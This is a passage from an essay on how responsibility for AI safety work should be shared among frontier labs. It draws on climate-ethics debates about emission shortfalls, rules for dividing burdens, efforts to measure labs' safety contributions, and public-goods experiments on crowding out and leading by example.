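Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate. A leader's example can bring rivals up to the leader's level at best. If disaster is likely unless every lab does 60 units of work on its own models, and the leader does 30, then rivals who fully matched the leader would also do only 30. In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, the best framework met only about a third of their standard, so such a shortfall is a real possibility.

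Karnofsky agrees that policies like Anthropic's cannot make the risk very low by themselves, and that "we can't leave this up to the companies". He defends these policies as a way to reduce risk gradually. He rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless safety measures improve dramatically, and that small improvements therefore achieve almost nothing. Amodei likewise holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz doubts that running a company with moderate caution will be enough.

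The value of the race to the top depends on who is right about this. If each improvement lowers the risk a little, raising C from 5 units to 15 is worthwhile even though A is only at 30. If safety is like the inspection body, which achieves nothing until all 60 units are in place, A gains little by getting its rivals to match it and would do better to press for rules that require the full amount.

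## How climate ethics has argued over missing emission cuts

Climate ethicists have made the most detailed attempt to apply the dispute about slack to a real problem. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the "emissions gap", which is the difference between what the world would emit in some future year if governments kept their pledges and what a given temperature limit allows.

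The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. According to UNEP's October 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), even if governments carry out all their pledges, including the conditional ones, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the path that would now overshoot 1.5°C of warming the least, and 6 billion tonnes above a path that stays below 2°C. Emissions need to fall 45 percent by 2035 to reach the more ambitious path, and the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 percent, according to *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026) from IIASA, a research institute that contributed to the UNEP report.

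The clearest default is the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which almost every country promised to set itself a climate target. Executive Order 14162, signed on 20 January 2025, directed US officials to withdraw, according to George Mason University's *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements, Executive Order 14162* (2025). The withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States is the world's second-largest emitter and the largest historically, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that its departure would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, roughly what the whole world adds in five years at current rates.

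The emissions gap is not quite the same as slack, because the Paris Agreement assigns no fair shares. Caney notes that each government chooses its own contribution, so a government can keep its promise and still do too little. Not every country with rising emissions is at fault, because some of the growth since 1990 came from poor countries trying to escape poverty.

### Injustice and irreversibility

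Schwenkenbecher argued in 2013 that states with the wealth and technology to cut emissions deeply should take up the slack, cutting more than they would have to if everyone complied. At the time, UNEP put the gap for 2020 at 8 to 13 billion tonnes, measured against a limit of 2°C. She admitted that this case was harder than the shallow pond, because the extra cuts would be expensive and no state could be sure that the gap would close. Her argument therefore relies on two features of the harm.

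One claim is that the harm is an injustice, because climate change hurts poor people most, now and in the future, although they did least to cause it. But it is hard to say that a worse climate policy harms people born later, because policy changes how people live, and so which people meet and have children. Someone born in a hotter 2100 might never have existed under a better policy. Schwenkenbecher sets this puzzle aside and agrees with the philosopher Henry Shue that if we have responsibilities to people we can significantly affect, we have them to whoever happens to live later.

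The other feature is that the harm is irreversible. A government that refuses to cut emissions can change its mind in ten years, but its later cuts will not undo the warming the delay caused, so persuading it eventually is no substitute for others making its missing cuts now. Spending on adaptation will help people cope with the extra storms and floods but will not prevent them. Shue wrote that failing to act now might set "the bottom limit on how bad things finally become".

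Events since 2013 have mostly supported Schwenkenbecher on this point. UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. Its most ambitious remaining path requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and nobody knows whether that is possible. But she also expected that waiting until after 2020 would make staying below 2°C unlikely. The 2026 report still describes a path with a 66 percent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C if steep cuts start at once. The world has lost options gradually, so a willing state that misses one deadline can't conclude that further cuts are pointless.

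### Why each cut helps

Schwenkenbecher argues that emission cuts are not like lifting the wardrobe, because every cut reduces the total, however little other countries do.

This seems to conflict with her warning that warming beyond 2°C will probably trigger irreversible changes at certain thresholds, since a cut that leaves the world above a threshold might achieve nothing. The two claims are compatible if nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie, because each tonne cut then slightly lowers the chance of crossing one. UNEP says that each fraction of a degree above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes to ice sheets, frozen soils and ocean currents.

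A country's extra cuts can also lead others to cut more. Advanced economies can develop clean technology that makes cuts cheaper elsewhere, and a country that manages without fossil fuels weakens the excuse that doing so is impossible. Schwenkenbecher thinks the political effect may matter most. In 2013 the European Union, Japan, Norway and New Zealand had promised larger cuts if other countries made similar commitments, so one country's effort could help bring about the cuts the others had promised.

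That last argument is weaker than it looks. The European Union promised to raise its target from 20 to 30 percent if other countries committed to comparable cuts in an international agreement. One country's extra cuts would not have met that condition, though they might have made an agreement more likely.

### The charge of unfairness

Two years before Schwenkenbecher's paper, Hohl and Roser defended a similar duty in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011) against objections that it is unfair and ineffective. They start from the claim that dangerous climate change violates human rights. This gives willing countries a reason to take up the slack, though other considerations could outweigh it.

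Hohl and Roser grant that the duty to make up for other countries' missing cuts is unfair, but deny that the unfairness cancels it. Schwenkenbecher agrees and sets three conditions for when a country should do extra despite the unfairness: the danger must be imminent, the loss must be irreversible, and the unfairness to that country must not exceed the unfairness to the victims.

To show that rich countries can pass this test, she cites the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 estimate that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5 percent of world output every year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 percent. The figures are old, and solar and wind power have since grown faster than even optimistic forecasts. The figures also compare costs and benefits for the whole world. A country that does more than its share pays the whole cost of its extra cuts but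 receives only a small part of the benefit, so the figures don't show that the extra burden is light. Schwenkenbecher's better argument is that every country must eventually bring its emissions close to zero, so taking up the slack means making the same transition sooner, with more of the expense at the start.

Schwenkenbecher also wants countries to restore fairness later. Those that defaulted should compensate those that did extra, and a country that cuts quickly now might be allowed to cut more slowly afterwards. The second form of repayment works only if the defaulters start complying. If they don't, there will still be slack when the willing country is due to slow down, and the argument for cutting quickly will apply again. She accepts that repayment may never come. She thinks this affects how much a country can do, but not whether it must do what it can.

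Her reply to Murphy goes further. His limit applies to duties to benefit people, and she argues that emitting greenhouse gases harms them. Duties not to harm are usually stricter. Her reply is strong as long as a country still has emissions to cut, because those emissions add to the danger whatever other countries do. Once a country reaches zero, it can do more only by helping others to cut, which a duty not to harm does not obviously require.

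### Carbon leakage

The charge of ineffectiveness rests largely on carbon leakage, which happens when cuts in one place raise emissions somewhere else. Suppose a country introduces a high carbon tax. Some of its steel mills close, and mills in countries without the tax make the steel instead. The country also buys less coal and oil, which lowers world prices a little, so other countries burn more. If the country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 12 million, the leakage rate is 12 percent.

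The standard estimates for broad policies in rich countries are more than a decade old. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put leakage from the cuts agreed in the Kyoto Protocol at about 5 to 20 percent. In 2012 the Energy Modeling Forum, which compares economic models, reported 5 to 19 percent, with an average of 12. These rates come from models, and heavily traded industries such as steel can have higher ones.

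Leakage at these rates makes taking up the slack more expensive. If 20 percent leaks, a country has to cut its own emissions by 25 million tonnes to reduce world emissions by 20 million. The effort would be futile only if leakage reached 100 percent. Cheaper clean technology can also counteract leakage, since other countries may adopt it for their own reasons.

How a country takes up the slack also matters. Schwenkenbecher allows a country to help others cut their emissions instead of making further cuts at home. Paying for a wind farm abroad doesn't drive steelmakers out of the country that pays, but it may crowd out a wind farm that the receiving government had already planned to build.

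### Whether anyone may insist

Miller also considers injustice and irreversibility relevant to judging these cases. But he finds only a humanitarian obligation, which nobody may enforce, whereas Schwenkenbecher argues for a moral duty.

No world government exists to force a state to exceed its share, so the disagreement mainly affects how states may pressure one another. Suppose Denmark has done its fair share and the United States has not. On Miller's view, other countries could not rightly impose tariffs on Danish goods to make Denmark do more, though they could perhaps impose them on American goods. That seems right as long as pressure on the United States has some chance of working. If it has none, people in low-lying countries lose protection that Denmark could afford to give them.

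McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, gives a different account of what defaulting states do wrong. He argues that developed states that refuse to do their part commit an injustice beyond the warming itself, because their refusal expresses disrespect to people alive today who have close ties to those most at risk. He bases shares of the burden mainly on ability to pay and allows adjustments for fairness in special cases, unless they would reduce the total contribution.

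In a 2011 article that Schwenkenbecher quotes, Shue observed that the two sides in climate negotiations each claimed only to be refusing to do more than their share until others did theirs. He thought this was inaccurate for the United States and several other rich countries, which were refusing to do even their own share. By insisting that others go first, they had turned an appeal to justice into an excuse for doing nothing. Shue thought that wealthy countries should do their share whatever anyone else did.

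His point makes the dispute less important in practice. If a country has made half of its fair share of cuts, Miller and Schwenkenbecher agree that it owes the other half and disagree only about what it owes beyond that.

### Six ways to respond

Taking up the slack is only one possible response when others default. Caney lists six:

1. Aim for a less ambitious target.
2. Reallocate responsibilities, so that those who comply do more.
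3. Allow climate policies that place unjustified burdens on third parties, such as a dam that displaces indigenous people.
4. Allow victims of climate change to impose burdens on the defaulters that would otherwise be wrong.
5. Compromise other moral ideals, for example by flooding a valley of great natural value to generate electricity.
6. Change the incentives, so that fewer agents default in future.

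The first response is easy to adopt without admitting it. UNEP recognised that the old goal was out of reach by measuring the gap against a path that exceeds 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100. This change of benchmark made the gap 16 billion tonnes instead of the 25 billion it would have been against last year's path.

Caney argues that no single response suits every agent. Agents differ in how much they have compared with what they are entitled to, so it would be reasonable to ask Germany, but not Bangladesh, to make extra cuts. They also differ in what they can change. Students can press a university to sell its fossil fuel shares, and a lawyer can bring a case against a polluter. Timing matters too, since a government can replace an old power station much more easily when it is due to close anyway.

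He also warns against judging each response by its effect on emissions alone. Biofuels were meant to replace oil, but critics linked them to higher food prices, land grabs and abuses of workers. A country that takes up the slack by growing more biofuel crops may only move the burden from future victims of climate change to poor people today.

Much of Caney's practical advice concerns incentives. Governments spent $548 billion on fossil fuel subsidies in 2013, four times what they spent on renewable energy, and only 8 percent of the money reached the poorest fifth of people. Ending such subsidies would reduce emissions without requiring any country to make up for another's missing cuts. He also recommends that campaigners publish league tables comparing governments' promises with their actions, much as the Future of Life Institute now does for AI companies.

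### From states to AI developers

AI most resembles the climate case in who is at risk, since in both the harm falls largely on outsiders. In both, too, no authority can make every defaulter do its share. The companies that promised safety frameworks in Seoul wrote those frameworks themselves, just as governments write their own climate pledges. Shue's point also applies to any lab that has not yet supplied its own 20 units.

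Irreversibility applies only partly to AI. Nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed millions, or recover a dangerous model's files once thieves had copied them widely. But if C fails to fund a study this year, A can often fund it next year with little harm, unless the danger arrives first. The danger from emissions is also much better established than the danger from AI, so Schwenkenbecher can assume that the danger is real, whereas a lab would have to argue for it.

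Climate and AI safety differ most in how contributions combine. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so Denmark can make up for American emissions by cutting its own. Lab A cannot make up for the weak safeguards on C's models by strengthening those on its own. It can make up for C's neglect only in shared goods, and some of those don't add up as emission cuts do. Making half of the missing emission cuts would still limit warming, but a half-built inspection body may protect nobody.

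States are not direct commercial rivals either. A country that cuts emissions faster may pay more for energy and lose some exports, but it will not go bankrupt or lose its territory to a more careless country. A lab that spends too much on covering for C could lose its customers to C, which might increase the danger. Economists have estimated how much of a country's emission cuts are offset by increases elsewhere, but nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. Gan's estimate of how much labs speed up in response to better safety research comes from an illustrative model.

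A third difference favours the labs, because one lab's research can cover for several others at once. Denmark has to pay again for each further tonne of emissions it avoids. But if A publishes a way to detect deception in models, B and C can copy it at almost no cost, although building it into their products takes further work. If C's missing 20 units would only have repeated research that A has already published, there may be no slack to take up.

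Clean technology is a closer counterpart to published research, and Caney suggests it may be the most pressing need of all. A government that does not care about the climate will still buy solar panels if they are the cheapest source of power. A safety tool will spread in the same way only if it saves rival developers money or trouble.

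## What a developer's fair share would be

The four views differ on what A and B owe beyond 20 units, but all of them treat 20 units as each lab's fair share. That figure is based on three equal labs. Real developers differ in size, wealth and the risk they create, so we must determine how much each one owed before we can say that one has done part of another's share.

A lab's fair share also depends on why it owes anything. In the rescue cases, the willing adult had nothing to do with how the children got into the water. But a lab that builds the most capable models has helped create the danger if those models are part of it.

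### Bystanders and contributors

A bystander could prevent a harm but did nothing to cause it, while a contributor helped create the danger. Most people hold a contributor to a stricter duty, which requires greater sacrifices and is less easily weakened by complaints about what others are doing. If I knocked the child into the pond, I can't object that my shoes are expensive or that another passer-by isn't helping.

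Someone who contributes to a danger owes its victims more help than a bystander does. The victims would not need help without the contributor, so helping them only restores safety that the contributor took away. A contributor can also usually avoid the duty by not creating the danger, whereas a bystander may be unlucky enough to pass a drowning child every day. The complaint that morality is too demanding is therefore weaker from a contributor. A lab also earns money from the models that put people at risk, and it is hard to see why it should keep the income while the public bears the risk.

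The strict duty has limits. Drivers expose other people to small risks every day, and we accept this because drivers carry insurance and nearly everyone gains from roads. A lab could reasonably defend its models in the same way for ordinary harms, but the defence is much weaker for a catastrophe that could kill people who never used the models or agreed to the risk.

A lab also can't claim to be a bystander on the grounds that somebody else would have built the same models. If two factories each release enough waste to poison a river, each is responsible for the harm even though the other's waste would have been enough to cause it.

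Amodei's claim that a careful company can lower the total risk is a better defence. If he is right, Anthropic adds to the danger in one way but reduces it by more in others. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest grade, but also calls it "arguably" the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, because it had the strongest model and emphasises AI that improves itself. These judgements are compatible, since the most careful lab may still add the most danger if its models are the most capable.

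### Offsetting a lab's own risk

Suppose that A's models account for half of the danger that the 60 units are meant to address. A's first 30 units then only offset the danger A itself has added. When the labs were equal, some of A's 30 units made up for what other labs failed to give, but now A does that only if it gives more than 30. Similarly, an airline that pays for enough new forest to absorb its own emissions has not offset any other airline's.

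This removes part of the dispute between the slack-taking and fair-share views, since defenders of both can agree that A owes the 30 units. It also weakens A's complaint against C, because A can't ask C to repay it for units 21 to 30, which A's own conduct made necessary.

Offsetting works less well for AI than for carbon, because a published test might protect people from misuse of C's models without protecting those endangered by the theft of A's models. Paying for a pedestrian crossing across town does not excuse a driver who runs somebody over. A lab therefore has to make its own models reasonably safe first and use offsets only for the risk that remains.

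Amodei accepts that a leading lab creates danger by speeding up the field. Sharing its safety work offsets that danger better than keeping the work private, because rivals can adopt the methods it publishes.

### Three rules for dividing the burden

Climate ethics offers three rules for sharing a burden like this one. The Prindle Institute's *What Dirty Dishes and the Paris Climate Agreement Have in Common* illustrates them with a kitchen full of dirty dishes. One roommate cooked a four-course dinner, some friends ate it, and another roommate is the only person with time to wash up. The polluter-pays principle gives the job to the cook, the beneficiary-pays principle gives it to the friends, and the ability-to-pay principle gives it to the roommate with time.

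In the climate case, the rules often pick out the same countries. The United States, for example, has produced a quarter of all historical emissions, its economy grew on fossil fuels, and it is rich. The rules can diverge sharply for AI developers.

Suppose that A has the most capable models and creates 50 percent of the risk, while B creates 30 percent and C creates 20. B has the largest business, with revenue of $60 billion against $30 billion for A and $10 billion for C. But C belongs to a wealthy parent company and has $12 billion to spare, while B has $6 billion and A has $2 billion. If 60 units are needed, the rules divide them as follows:

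| Lab | Owes by risk created | Owes by revenue | Owes by money to spare | Actually supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 | 6 | 20 |
| B | 18 | 36 | 18 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 6 | 36 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

A's 20 units are more than three times what it owes by money to spare but only two-thirds of what it owes by risk, so A is generous under the first rule and a free rider under the second. The total is 10 units short under every rule, but the rule determines which labs are at fault. By risk, A is 10 units short and C is 2 short. By revenue, only B is short, by 16 units. By money to spare, only C is short, by 26.

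### Problems with each rule

Dividing the burden by risk fits the contributor's stricter duty best, but it is the hardest rule to apply. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If so, the risk may not divide neatly among them. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 percent while three labs race, but would be 4 percent if any one of them left, because the other two would slow down. Each lab's presence then adds 6 percentage points, so the three contributions add up to 18 points, more than the total risk of 10. We could scale the figures down and assign each lab a third, but that would be a convention for dividing the burden and wouldn't show how much of the risk each lab caused.

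C might say that it honestly doubts the danger. The Prindle Institute describes someone who tips garden waste into a hole on what seems to be empty land, and later learns that the hole was a neighbour's new well. Most of us would still expect that person to pay for the damage, even though the mistake was honest. Similarly, if the danger turns out to be real, C's doubts might excuse it from blame but it might still have to pay.

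Strict liability would put a version of this rule into law. Under it, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI development and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Strict liability also makes a company pay only after the harm has happened, and a company that could pay for only a tenth of a disaster's damage has too little financial reason to prevent it.

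If the burden is divided according to benefit, companies that never train a model also owe a share. The Prindle Institute uses Australia as its climate example. Australia is the world's second-largest exporter of coal for power stations, and counting the emissions from that coal would more than double its emissions per person. Companies that sell chips or rent out data centres profit from AI in a similar way. But benefit is hard to define. A lab can have high revenue and still lose money, and its owners can grow rich before it makes a profit. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 valued xAI at roughly $250 billion, according to the Future of Life Institute. If benefit were measured by valuation, xAI's share would be large regardless of its revenue.

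Ability to pay is easier to estimate, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* collects data on the revenue, funding, staff and computing power of many developers. But a lab that spends everything it earns on computing power may have nothing left over. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. Because this spending is a choice, a fair measure would count what a lab could have spent on safety before it bought computing power.

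The lab best able to do the work need not be the one that pays for it. If A has the best researchers and C has the most money, C could fund A's team or an independent institute. With C funding its team, A would supply more units than it owes but bear only its own share of the cost.

The risk rule should come first, because people who create a danger have the strongest duty to deal with it. Ability to pay can settle who covers what those who create the risk can't afford. Nobody can measure each lab's share of the risk well, but a lab's training compute might serve as a rough substitute, because more capable models generally need more of it. This measure would treat a careful lab and a careless one of the same size alike, so it would need adjusting for the quality of their safeguards.

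### Whether neglect can be measured

To show that a lab has neglected its share, we need to know how much it owed and how much it supplied, and even how much it supplied is hard to find out.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators and a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 0.9.

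These scores are a poor measure of safety goods. Only about three of the indicators deal directly with them: published safety research, support for outside researchers, and engagement with safety regulation. Most of the rest concern how a company treats its own models, staff and users, so a lab could earn a respectable grade while contributing few safety goods. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves. It admits that it has difficulty telling whether a company is doing little or just not disclosing what it does.

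The institute's count of published research is closer to what we need. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI, such as studies of dangerous capabilities and of what goes on inside models, and excludes work on making models more capable.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
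| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the entries up to July 2025. The institute added the later ones, so some changes after that date may reflect the change of compiler. The institute also did its own search for work by the smaller publishers. A company with a zero may still have supplied something. DeepSeek, for instance, releases models that outside researchers can study.

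Another analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), measured the proportion of each lab's publications that dealt with safety. It used a language model to classify 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The proportion rose at OpenAI and fell steadily at Anthropic, although the institute's count shows Anthropic publishing more safety work each year from 2023 to 2025. Both findings could be right if Anthropic's other publications grew faster. But the analysis missed many posts that appear only on Anthropic's alignment blog, so the fall may be partly an error.

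Both methods count what a lab released without adjusting for the company's size or what it gave up to do the work, so a short post counts the same as a project that took a large team two years.

Staff numbers would help, but labs rarely disclose them. When the institute's survey asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for staff working on the safety of its own products. Spending totals can mislead too. Anthropic lists a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and a $150 million fellowship programme that places people in nonprofits. These may do a great deal of good, but they are not safety goods, because their purpose is not to reduce AI risk.

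### Compute as a yardstick

Labs could instead report how much of their compute they spend on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed disclosing how labs divide their compute and included a snapshot of the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure is self-reported, covers about a week, and doesn't separate safety work that others can use from work on Anthropic's own models. Compute share may also understate safety research that needs many people but few chips, such as writing standards or studying how a model could help a terrorist.

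There is also no accepted target for comparison. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes devoting 25 percent of compute to safety once models score 205 on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. Nuclear operators spend that money on their own plants, so the comparison might help determine how much a lab should spend on its own safeguards, but it is of little use for determining the lab's share of the common work.

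Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing jobs, have the records audited and publish the totals for each use. They think companies could cheat the basic scheme too easily, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to verify the slowdown they have in mind, in which capability research might fall from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, but far too imprecise to show whether a lab had spent 5 or 7 percent on safety.

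The percentage also doesn't show who bears the burden. A lab can take compute for safety from its capability research, which delays its next model, or from its customers, which reduces their service. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice and finds that taking compute from customers, with most of the safety work done early, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. If that is right, a lab could contribute a lot to safety without slowing its capability research much, and its customers would bear most of the burden.

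Existing evidence can reveal gross neglect. A leading developer that has published no safety research in more than three years, and can point to no other contribution, has probably supplied less than its share on any of the three rules. But the evidence can't show whether a lab that owes 20 units has supplied 18 or 22, and the slack-taking and fair-share views disagree about whether that lab must supply a twenty-first. For now, when a lab claims to be doing more than its share, others have to rely on its own accounts.

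### Governments and investors

The shares discussed so far belong only to the labs. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend on the people who build it and on "the societies that govern it", which suggests that governments have a share too. They can pay, and only they can compel a developer to act. They also benefit as customers, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

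Some governments already contribute; public institutes in Britain and the United States, for example, test Anthropic's models. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the labs' voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

If a government ought to supply 15 of the 60 units, three equal labs owe 15 each. If the government then supplies nothing, the dispute over whether the others must take up the slack starts again, with the government in C's place. A lab can also use the government's share as an excuse for its own inaction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" for a company building highly advanced AI.

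Government money also comes largely from the public, so paying for safety goods out of general taxation would make the people most in need of protection pay to reduce a danger that companies created. Under the risk rule, a levy on developers would be fairer.

Investors gain from AI whether or not they influence how a lab behaves, so the benefit rule gives them a share. They already pay part of it indirectly, since a lab can't return the money it spends on safety to shareholders. Charging them separately for the same work would count the burden twice.

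Investors also have a say in how much the lab may spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute notes that the law may require the managers of an ordinary company to put shareholders' returns first, even when this endangers others. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, has a legal duty to consider wider interests as well. xAI adopted a similar status in April 2023 and gave it up in May 2024. Investors who press a lab to give up this status bear some responsibility for the safety work it later refuses to fund. Those who sell their shares at a profit before any harm occurs are the hardest to hold responsible, because they keep the gain while the lab and the public are left with the risk.

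## What experiments and industries show about crowding out

How much good a careful lab does by exceeding its fair share depends partly on whether its rivals respond by doing less or more. Economists have studied such responses in experiments with students for more than thirty years, and other dangerous industries have tried to make companies raise one another's standards.

### Forced contributions

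In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) set up conditions in which standard theory predicts complete crowding out. The 108 students played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to keep or put into a shared fund. The payoffs gave a selfish player reason to put in three tokens, although the group would have earned most if everyone had put in six. In some sessions, a tax moved two of each player's tokens into the fund. A selfish player should then have added only one more, leaving the total unchanged.

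Players without the tax contributed 2.78 tokens on average. Taxed players contributed 3.35, including the two-token tax, so the tax raised contributions by only 0.57 tokens, which is crowding out of 71.5 percent. Crowding out rose to 84 percent in the last round before the groups changed.

Part of the remaining gain may have come from compulsion, since taxed players could not choose totals of zero or one token, which made up about 16 percent of untaxed players' choices. But taxed players also chose totals of four or more tokens 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for untaxed players. Andreoni suggests that people like to give but dislike being exploited, and the tax guaranteed that everyone else would give at least two tokens. If labs behave similarly, a law requiring every developer to fund a minimum of shared safety work might make B more willing to give more than the minimum.

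Later experiments found more crowding out. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* used two levels of tax and reshuffled the groups every round. It could not reject complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, and found incomplete crowding out only in the one closest to Andreoni's design.

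Crowding out seems to be much weaker outside the laboratory. The statistical studies of charities that Andreoni cites estimate it at 5 to 28 percent. A later review, *Government support and charitable donations*, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed lower donations where government support was higher. But IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence of crowding out. One possible reason it is weaker outside the laboratory is that most donors have little idea what the government gives to a charity, while players in an experiment can see the tax. AI developers read one another's papers, so in this respect they are more like the players than the donors.

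### When one player gives first

A tax differs from a rival's voluntary gift. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) ran the closest laboratory test of the two-lab model in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*. They paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham, gave each player 17 tokens, and made the shared fund worth more to one player in each pair than to the other. As in Varian's theory, a selfish second player should give one token less for each token the first player gives.

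When the two players' interests differed moderately, the results were:

| Who gives first | Total predicted for selfish players | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Both give at once | 15 | 14.3 |
| The player who values the fund less | 15 | 13.3 |
| The player who values the fund more | 6 | 10.2 |

The total fell in the last case because the keener player could commit to giving little and leave the other to contribute. A conscientious lab would do the opposite, but the second movers' reactions are still relevant to its prospects. They often punished a stingy first player by giving less than was in their own interest, but were much less willing to reward a generous one. With experience, they punished more and rewarded less.

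Gächter and colleagues also ran a version in which the players' interests differed much more, as A's and C's do. When the keener player went first, the results came close to the prediction for selfish players. The keener player supplied nearly all of the good and earned 1,164 points on average, while the other earned 1,373. This is fairly direct evidence that generosity alone does little to get a rival to contribute when that rival cares much less about the good.

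These experiments fixed the order of play, but Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) let players choose when to commit and found that they tended to delay. The keener players did not use the chance to commit to a low contribution. Delay does little harm in a game lasting a few minutes, but it could matter a great deal if labs wait for one another while a danger grows.

### How many people match others

Many people give more when others give more, which economists call conditional cooperation. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this with 44 students in Zurich. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four group members, so a selfish player should give nothing. Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. The table determined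 the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group.

Half the students gave more as the others gave more, and about 30 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to ten tokens and then cut back, as lab B did in the model with a penalty for falling behind. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled more than 7,000 observations from 17 replications and found that the pattern was largely stable.

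Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than they expected from others, and only four of the 44 students matched exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions usually decline when people play repeatedly. If labs A and B each supplied 20 units this year, and each then gave 90 percent of what the other had given the year before, each would be supplying about 12 units after five years. To stop the decline, one lab would have to give more than its rival had just given.

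Some of the apparent cooperation may be confusion. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that questionnaires like the one used in Zurich can misclassify confused players as people who want to match others. A company with lawyers and accountants is unlikely to be confused in that way, so conditional cooperators may be less common among labs than the student results suggest.

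### Leading by example

Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, collected the original data from 14 experiments in which a randomly chosen leader contributed first and the rest of the group responded. Eleven of the experiments also included groups without a leader. Having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points of what the players had been given, and the gain lasted throughout the experiments. Leaders contributed 59.6 percent on average and followers 47.8 percent.

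Followers gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. In the example of the three labs, a unit costs its supplier $1 million and saves each lab $400,000, so A loses $600,000 on every extra unit if nobody responds. If B and C responded at the same rate as the followers, each adding 0.7 units, the total would rise by 2.4 units and A would lose only $40,000. If only B responded, A would lose $320,000.

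These experiments cannot show the kind of crowding out in the two-lab model. Each token is worth the same no matter how many others the group has contributed, so a selfish follower gives nothing from the start and has nothing to cut. In the experiment by Gächter and colleagues, where extra tokens became less valuable, a generous first player attracted much less support. This suggests that A's example will be less effective the more A has done of what B wanted and the less useful work remains.

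Eisenkopf and Kölpin confirm that leaders earn less than their followers, a pattern others have called the "leader's curse". Leaders in these experiments could not lose their position by giving too much, but a lab that falls behind commercially may lose its influence over other labs.

In experiments by Gürerk, letting leaders reward or punish individual members raised contributions more than having leaders set an example, and adding example-setting to these powers brought no further improvement. A lab has few such powers over a rival, though it can refuse to share a tool or leave the rival out of a joint project.

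### Groups that must reach a target

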